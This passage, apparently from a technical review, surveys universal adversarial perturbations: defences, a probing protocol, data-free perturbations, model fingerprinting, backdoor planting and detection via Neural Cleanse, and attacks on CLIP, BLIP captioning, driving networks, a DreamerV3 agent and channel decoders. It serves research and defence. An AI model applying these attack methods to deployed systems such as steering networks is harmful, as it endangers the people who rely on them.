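After universal adversarial training, a network's accuracy against patches was 41% when the search for a patch started from random values, but only 9% when it started from real images. The network had learned to resist the kind of patch that a random start leads to, so the first figure overstated its protection. Against perturbations, the most damaging search started from patterns found earlier in training. Some of the old regions were evidently still there, but fresh searches no longer found them. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that training has filled a region, for much the same reason that random noise was weak evidence about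 the region's size.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to universal adversarial training. Metzen and colleagues changed its perturbation in steps of about an eighth of the limit, while Shafahi's team used steps as large as the limit. Metzen and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome because they were promoting a rival method.

Training on patches raised accuracy on clean images from 55% to 59%, much as Szegedy's early retraining had slightly improved results on ordinary digits. Training on perturbations lowered it to 48%. One possible reason for the difference is that a patch leaves 86% of the picture intact, so the network can ignore the patch and still use fine detail elsewhere.

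### What robustness costs

Meta adversarial training took about two days on a single graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on clean images and by a further 9 under the strongest attack. This is the highest estimate here of the time and accuracy lost to defending against universal perturbations, and it applies to an attacker who searches hard and may change every number in an image by 20 levels.

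Recent work tries to repair a finished network instead of training one from the start. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* begins with a measurement of how evenly a layer's units respond. It converts the outputs of a layer into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1 and computes their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is low when a few units account for most of the response. In the deep layers of the networks tested, images with a universal perturbation had much lower entropy than clean ones. The method changes clean images, within a size limit, to lower this entropy, and trains the network to label the results correctly. It needs at most 5% of the original training data and never computes a universal perturbation.

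The team tested the repair on seven networks, against attacks that push every image towards one chosen label.

| Average result | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Images given the attacker's label | 79.4% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 12.6% | 69.3% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 percentage points on average, and the repair took 19 minutes. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, clean accuracy also fell by 2 points, and accuracy under attack rose from 13.4% to 61.7% after 8 minutes of training. VGG-19's clean accuracy fell by 4 points, and its accuracy under attack reached only 43.1%. The method works without training on universal perturbations, which suggests that a lack of such examples is not the only cause of the vulnerability. Another cause may be that the networks give a few features too much influence, though the low-entropy images also lie outside the data distribution,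 and training on them could help by filling space there.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes another attempt to reduce the drawbacks of this training, which uses a separate perturbation for each class instead of a single one for all. The rationale is that a perturbation meant for all classes forces the network to learn changes that are irrelevant to any one class, which bends the decision boundary more sharply around the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team had linked this kind of curvature to universal perturbations in 2017. The method also runs the attack and the training in parallel. It reportedly protected better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with less computation.

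The loss of clean accuracy and the extra training time depend heavily on the attack. Less than an hour of extra training can substantially protect an already trained ImageNet classifier against perturbations that push images toward a chosen label, though it lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Accuracy under attack is still about 9 points below clean accuracy for ResNet50 and 23 points below for VGG-19 (arithmetic).

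## Universal perturbations as a probe of trained models, up to 2026

Researchers can use a universal perturbation to examine a network as well as to attack it. They add one fixed vector to thousands of inputs and count how many predicted labels change. This gives them information that test accuracy does not, because the perturbed inputs land where ordinary test inputs almost never lie. The conclusions they can draw about regions that training left unconstrained depend on what else they measure.

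### The probing protocol

Together, the checks from earlier experiments make up a simple protocol.

1. Split the inputs into two sets and compute a perturbation $v$ on one of them.
2. Add $v$ to the other set, which the search never used, and record the fooling rate.
3. Repeat this with $v$ scaled to several norms.
4. Repeat it with random noise of the same norms.
5. Record which labels the inputs move to, and which label the network gives to $v$ alone.
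6. Repeat everything on a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start.

If a universal perturbation also works on unseen inputs, many decision boundaries can be crossed in the same direction. The noise measurement shows how much of the effect comes from that direction rather than from the size of the change.

Measuring at several norms shows where the boundaries lie. Let $u$ be the direction of $v$, and let $D_u(x)$ be the distance from input $x$ to the first label change along $u$. As long as the original label does not return further out, the fooling rate at norm $s$ is

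$$F(s) = \mathbb{P}\big(D_u(x) \le s\big).$$

The increase in the fooling rate from $F(1000)$ to $F(2000)$ is then the share of inputs whose boundary lies between those distances. If the rate falls at larger norms, some inputs have regained their original label, so moving along $u$ must have taken them into an enclosed region and out the other side. Suppose every image had a pocket along $u$ between distances of 1,500 and 2,500. The fooling rate would be 100% at 2,000 and 0% at 3,000. If a half-space began at 1,500 instead, the rate would be 100% at both. A test at 2,000 alone can't distinguish a pocket from a half-space, and many published fooling rates are measured at only one norm.

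*Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* concludes that a dominant label, one given to most perturbed images, need not fill a large part of the input space. On VGG-16, a perturbation with a fooling rate of 97.4% moved 90.1% of the validation images to the label "brain coral". Random noise strong enough to fool the network on 42.7% of images moved only 0.1% of them there, the share expected if all 1,000 labels were equally likely. Strictly, the noise test shows only that noise around photographs rarely reaches the brain-coral region. That region could still be large, because noise can miss even a half-space.

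The dominant label also depends on how the perturbation was made. In the team's experiments, perturbations computed from images of a single class worked almost as well as those computed from all classes, but changing the class changed the dominant label. The label therefore reflects both the network and the direction that the search happened to find.

Step 6 comes closest to testing whether a region is unlearned. If two networks trained on the same data give the perturbed inputs different labels, the data did not determine those labels. Agreement is harder to interpret because it could come from a pattern in the data or from the networks' shared design. The "sea lion" perturbation gave mixed results, as networks outside the VGG family also made errors, but almost never the intended one.

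### What the probe can miss

A failed search doesn't prove that no universal perturbation exists. If $N$ random directions all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about $3/N$ of all directions work. After a thousand failures, up to about 0.3% of directions could still work, and a single working direction would be a negligible share of all directions. Gradient-based searches do much better, but their success can depend heavily on the starting point, as Metzen's team found with patches.

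A successful search also covers very little of the space, because the protocol examines only one line through each photograph. Labels just off that line may differ. Testing random mixtures of several perturbations, as Tramèr's team did for MNIST, would cover some of the space between them.

Adding more perturbations of the same kind does not necessarily change the labels of more images. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* compares five perturbations for VGG-16, each of which left the labels of between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images unchanged. Any two perturbations had between 1,028 and 1,096 of these images in common. If each perturbation had left a random set of images unchanged, the expected overlap would be fewer than 40 images (calculated from the counts above).

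The resistant images tended to contain strong edges or repetitive patterns. Perhaps the network responds so strongly to these patterns that the perturbation cannot outweigh them. The other four perturbations add little information about the boundaries around these images.

### Perturbations made without training data

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* computes perturbations directly from a network's weights, without using any photographs. It removes the nonlinear parts from a copy of the network, so that each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The perturbation for a class lowers that class's score relative to the average score of the other classes. Because each class has its own perturbation, the method is not fully universal, and an attacker has to know an image's class to choose the right perturbation.

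The paper starts with a separate perturbation for each image and simplifies it in two stages. The table shows the fooling rates. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, 16 levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 levels for ImageNet.

| How the perturbation is made | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each image, towards the nearest other class | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
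| For each image, towards the average of the other classes | 81.5% | 83.9% | 96.2% |
| For a whole class, from the simplified network's weights | 87.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% |

Removing the nonlinear parts and the dependence on individual images lowered the fooling rate on VGG-16 by about 50 percentage points, to 46%. That is still far above the paper's figure of 8–10% for random perturbations, although the dataset behind that range is not specified. A large part of the vulnerability is therefore in the simplest linear summary of the weights, as Goodfellow's team would have predicted.

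Data-free perturbations are computed from weights that came from training data, and the transfer results suggest that the network did learn something along these directions. Perturbations computed from ResNet-50's weights fooled ResNet-50 on 33.8% of images, but fooled VGG-16 on 48.1% and VGG-F on 46.3%. Random starting weights could not produce this agreement between networks, so it must come from the photographs they trained on or from features of their design. Vulnerability also varied by class in a similar way across networks. A class's fooling rates on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differed by 11 percentage points on average.

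The same paper examines an MNIST network before and after adversarial training. Random vectors from the five main directions of the single-image perturbations had an average fooling rate of 36% before this training and 1.7% after it. The paper also fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of digits. The fit was good ($R^2$ of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries in the ordinary network and for none in the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training evidently removed most of what the boundaries had in common, although each image might still have adversarial examples of its own.

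*Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* uses regular stripes and checkerboards, made without optimisation or access to the network. These patterns fooled image classifiers and disrupted networks that locate objects or label every pixel. A stripe pattern contains no information about a particular network's weights, so the weakness must be common to many networks, possibly because image networks rely heavily on fine texture, which the stripes overwhelm.

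### Copied models and planted backdoors

If a universal perturbation reflects how a network's boundaries line up, it should help to identify copies of that network. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Their method checks whether a rival has copied a network by training a new one on its answers. The owner computes universal perturbations for the original network, adds them to selected images and records how the suspect network's outputs change. An encoder, trained on examples of copied and independent networks, converts these responses, called fingerprints, into a similarity score. Peng's team reported that 20 fingerprints were enough to identify copies with more than 99.99% confidence.

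Fooling rates alone are too coarse to identify a copy, because perturbations also transfer between networks that are not copies of each other, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The method relies on a copy responding more like the original than an independent network does.

Universal perturbations can help detect backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training images that carry a small mark, the trigger, and all have the same wrong label. The trained network works normally unless an input contains the trigger. For each label, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest patch that moves all inputs to that label. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the method flags that label as the likely target of a backdoor. In the main experiments, it flagged all six backdoored networks.

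Ordinary networks can also have labels that are unusually easy to reach, so the method depends on the planted label standing out from the others. A large trigger makes it stand out less.

Backdoors also show that a universal perturbation is not always evidence of unlearned space. The attacker's images trained the network to give a specific output when the trigger appears. Yet the protocol would give much the same result as for an accidental weakness, with a high fooling rate on unseen images, little effect from noise and a single dominant label.

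### Newer image and image-text models

Many studies from 2025 and 2026 still find universal perturbations, though often in networks that are several years old. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. It starts from many random patterns and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. The resulting perturbation lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Even the transformer, which lost the least accuracy, dropped by about 23 percentage points.

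One of the team's examples shows why a comparison with noise of equal norm is necessary. The nearly random pattern from the first generation had a misclassification score of 0.516, and after 64 generations the score was 0.547. These scores match 33 and 35 out of 64, so the improvement may be just two images. In this example, the search mainly made the pattern fainter while keeping its effect.

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and many larger image-text systems use it to process images. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reported single perturbations that fooled a range of CLIP models and systems built on them, across different datasets and tasks. A perturbation that disrupts a shared image encoder can affect all the systems that use it.

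*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a 2022 image-captioning model, by changing seven of the 577 square patches into which BLIP divides an image, or about 1.2% of the picture. Parekh computed the changes from 20 images and tested them on 50 from a different dataset. BLIP produced the attacker's chosen caption for 94–96% of the test images. With only 50 images, a measured rate of 94% is compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 98% (our calculation).

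The success rate depended on the chosen word. With three altered patches, it was 76% for "pillow" and 24% for "dough", and with seven it was 98% and 86%. The result shows that a few small areas can override the rest of the picture. It is not comparable with a fooling rate for perturbations limited to 10 intensity levels, because the attack doesn't limit how much the pixels inside a patch may change.

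### Driving models and agents

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that convert camera images directly into steering and speed commands. CILR and CILRS drive in a simulated town, and MotionTransformer was tested on videos of real roads. The table shows the average change in the networks' commands.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Steering | Speed | Frames with a steering change above 3.5° |
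|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 2 levels | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 96.3% |
| CILR | 2 levels | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h | 90.5% |
| MotionTransformer | 5 levels | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h | 33.5% |

MotionTransformer may have changed less because it also uses a separate record of motion between frames, which the attack left alone.

These are large effects for such small changes, but the experiment omits two parts of the protocol. The team computed a separate perturbation for each video (15 to 66 frames) and measured its effect on those same frames. Successive frames of one street are nearly identical, so a perturbation that works on all of them may not work on another street. The paper also gives no results for random noise. The perturbations made for CILRS transferred only weakly to CILR, although the two networks have similar designs. Overall, the results are good evidence that the networks are sensitive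 to small changes, but only weakly support the existence of a direction shared across driving scenes.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) studied three driving systems that describe the road in words before choosing an action. They placed printed patterns on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. Each pattern has to work as the car approaches and its view changes, so it is universal over the frames of a drive. Patterns made for one system kept 73–91% of their success when used on another. Transferred patterns influenced 64.7–79.4% of frames, compared with 78.5–89.1% for patterns used on the system they were made for.

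Transfer was strongest between systems with CLIP-based image encoders. This fits the explanation that networks share vulnerabilities when they have learned similar features. But the patterns are plainly visible, so they provide little evidence about faint perturbations that cover the whole image.

An agent that acts over time could, in principle, recover from a misleading image when the next one arrives. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested DreamerV3, which chooses its actions from an internal summary of what it has seen. The team trained it on three tasks and compared several attacks, each limited to 24 levels. One attack added the same universal perturbation to every image.

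| Task | Reward without attack | Reward with the universal perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a simulated figure walk | 952 | 731 | 23% |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| Crafter, a survival game | 10.1 | 7.1 | 30% |

On the walking task, the fixed pattern caused a greater loss than any of four attacks that could change the perturbation from frame to frame. Those attacks caused losses of 2% to 19%. According to the team, the agent's internal summary dilutes perturbations that vary between frames but can't average out a fixed pattern, which has the same effect every time. In Pong, three of the four attacks did more damage than the fixed pattern.

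The team's own attack also changes with each frame, but uses only 32 directions in the agent's 12,288-dimensional input space. The team found these directions by recording perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. The attack reduced the walking reward by 26%, compared with 7% with 32 random directions. The main 32 directions accounted for over 95% of the recorded perturbations' total squared length. The agent therefore has a small set of vulnerable directions that recur from frame to frame, much like the subspace that Moosavi-Dezfooli's team found in CaffeNet.

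The evidence for the universal perturbation is weaker. The paper does not report the effect of plain random noise, and the perturbation's size of 24 levels is more than twice the usual limit of 10. Each result is supposed to be an average over five episodes, but every average reported for Pong is a whole number, which is unlikely for five separate games. The differences between attacks in Pong may therefore be unreliable.

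### Channel decoders

A channel decoder recovers a message from a noisy transmission. The sender adds redundant bits and transmits each bit as +1 or −1. The channel adds random noise to every value, and the decoder works out the most likely original message. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) compares two neural decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, with two classical algorithms. The comparison includes random perturbations of equal norm.

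The table covers one code with 121 bits per message, at the lowest noise level tested. Each figure is the number of messages per decoding error, so a lower figure means more errors. The team made all the adversarial perturbations for ECCT and tried them on the other decoders.

| Decoder | No perturbation | Random | Universal | Made for each signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT (neural) | 11,000 | 3,600 | 200 or 800 | 17 |
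| CrossMPT (neural) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| Min-sum (classical) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product (classical) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The paper gives two different figures for ECCT under the universal perturbation. Depending on which is right, the perturbation caused between 4 and 18 times as many errors as random noise. It also transferred to CrossMPT but had much less effect on the classical algorithms. The contrast almost disappears with more channel noise. At the highest noise level, ECCT made an error every 8.6 messages without a perturbation and every 5.1 messages with the universal one.

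The size of these perturbations is unclear. The paper limits their length to a thousandth of the received signal's length, but also describes the limit as a thousandth of the signal's energy. Energy is the square of length, so the energy limit would allow a perturbation about 32 times as long. A general bound for Gaussian noise helps to decide between them. If a decoder makes an error with probability $p$, then shifting every signal by the same vector of length $s$ can raise that probability to at most

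$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{s}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the channel noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ECCT, this works out at one error in about 10,000 messages under the length limit and one in about 670 under the energy limit. One in 800 is therefore possible only under the energy limit, and one in 200 is too high for either.

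The results for random noise are also puzzling. Even under the energy limit, random noise would increase the variance of the channel noise by only half a percent, too little to explain why ECCT made three times as many errors. The contrast between neural and classical decoders may still hold, but the absolute figures need checking.

If the contrast holds, it matters for the idea of unlearned regions. Photographs lie near a thin surface, and most explanations of universal perturbations rely on the empty space around it. Channel noise instead spreads the training signals in every direction around each correct message. Under the energy limit, a universal perturbation changes each received value by about 0.035, while the channel noise typically changes it by 0.5, so the perturbed signals stay well within the range of the training data. But decoding errors are so rare at this noise level that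 training includes few examples near the boundaries where they occur. A neural decoder could therefore place those boundaries badly even though no part of the surrounding space is empty.
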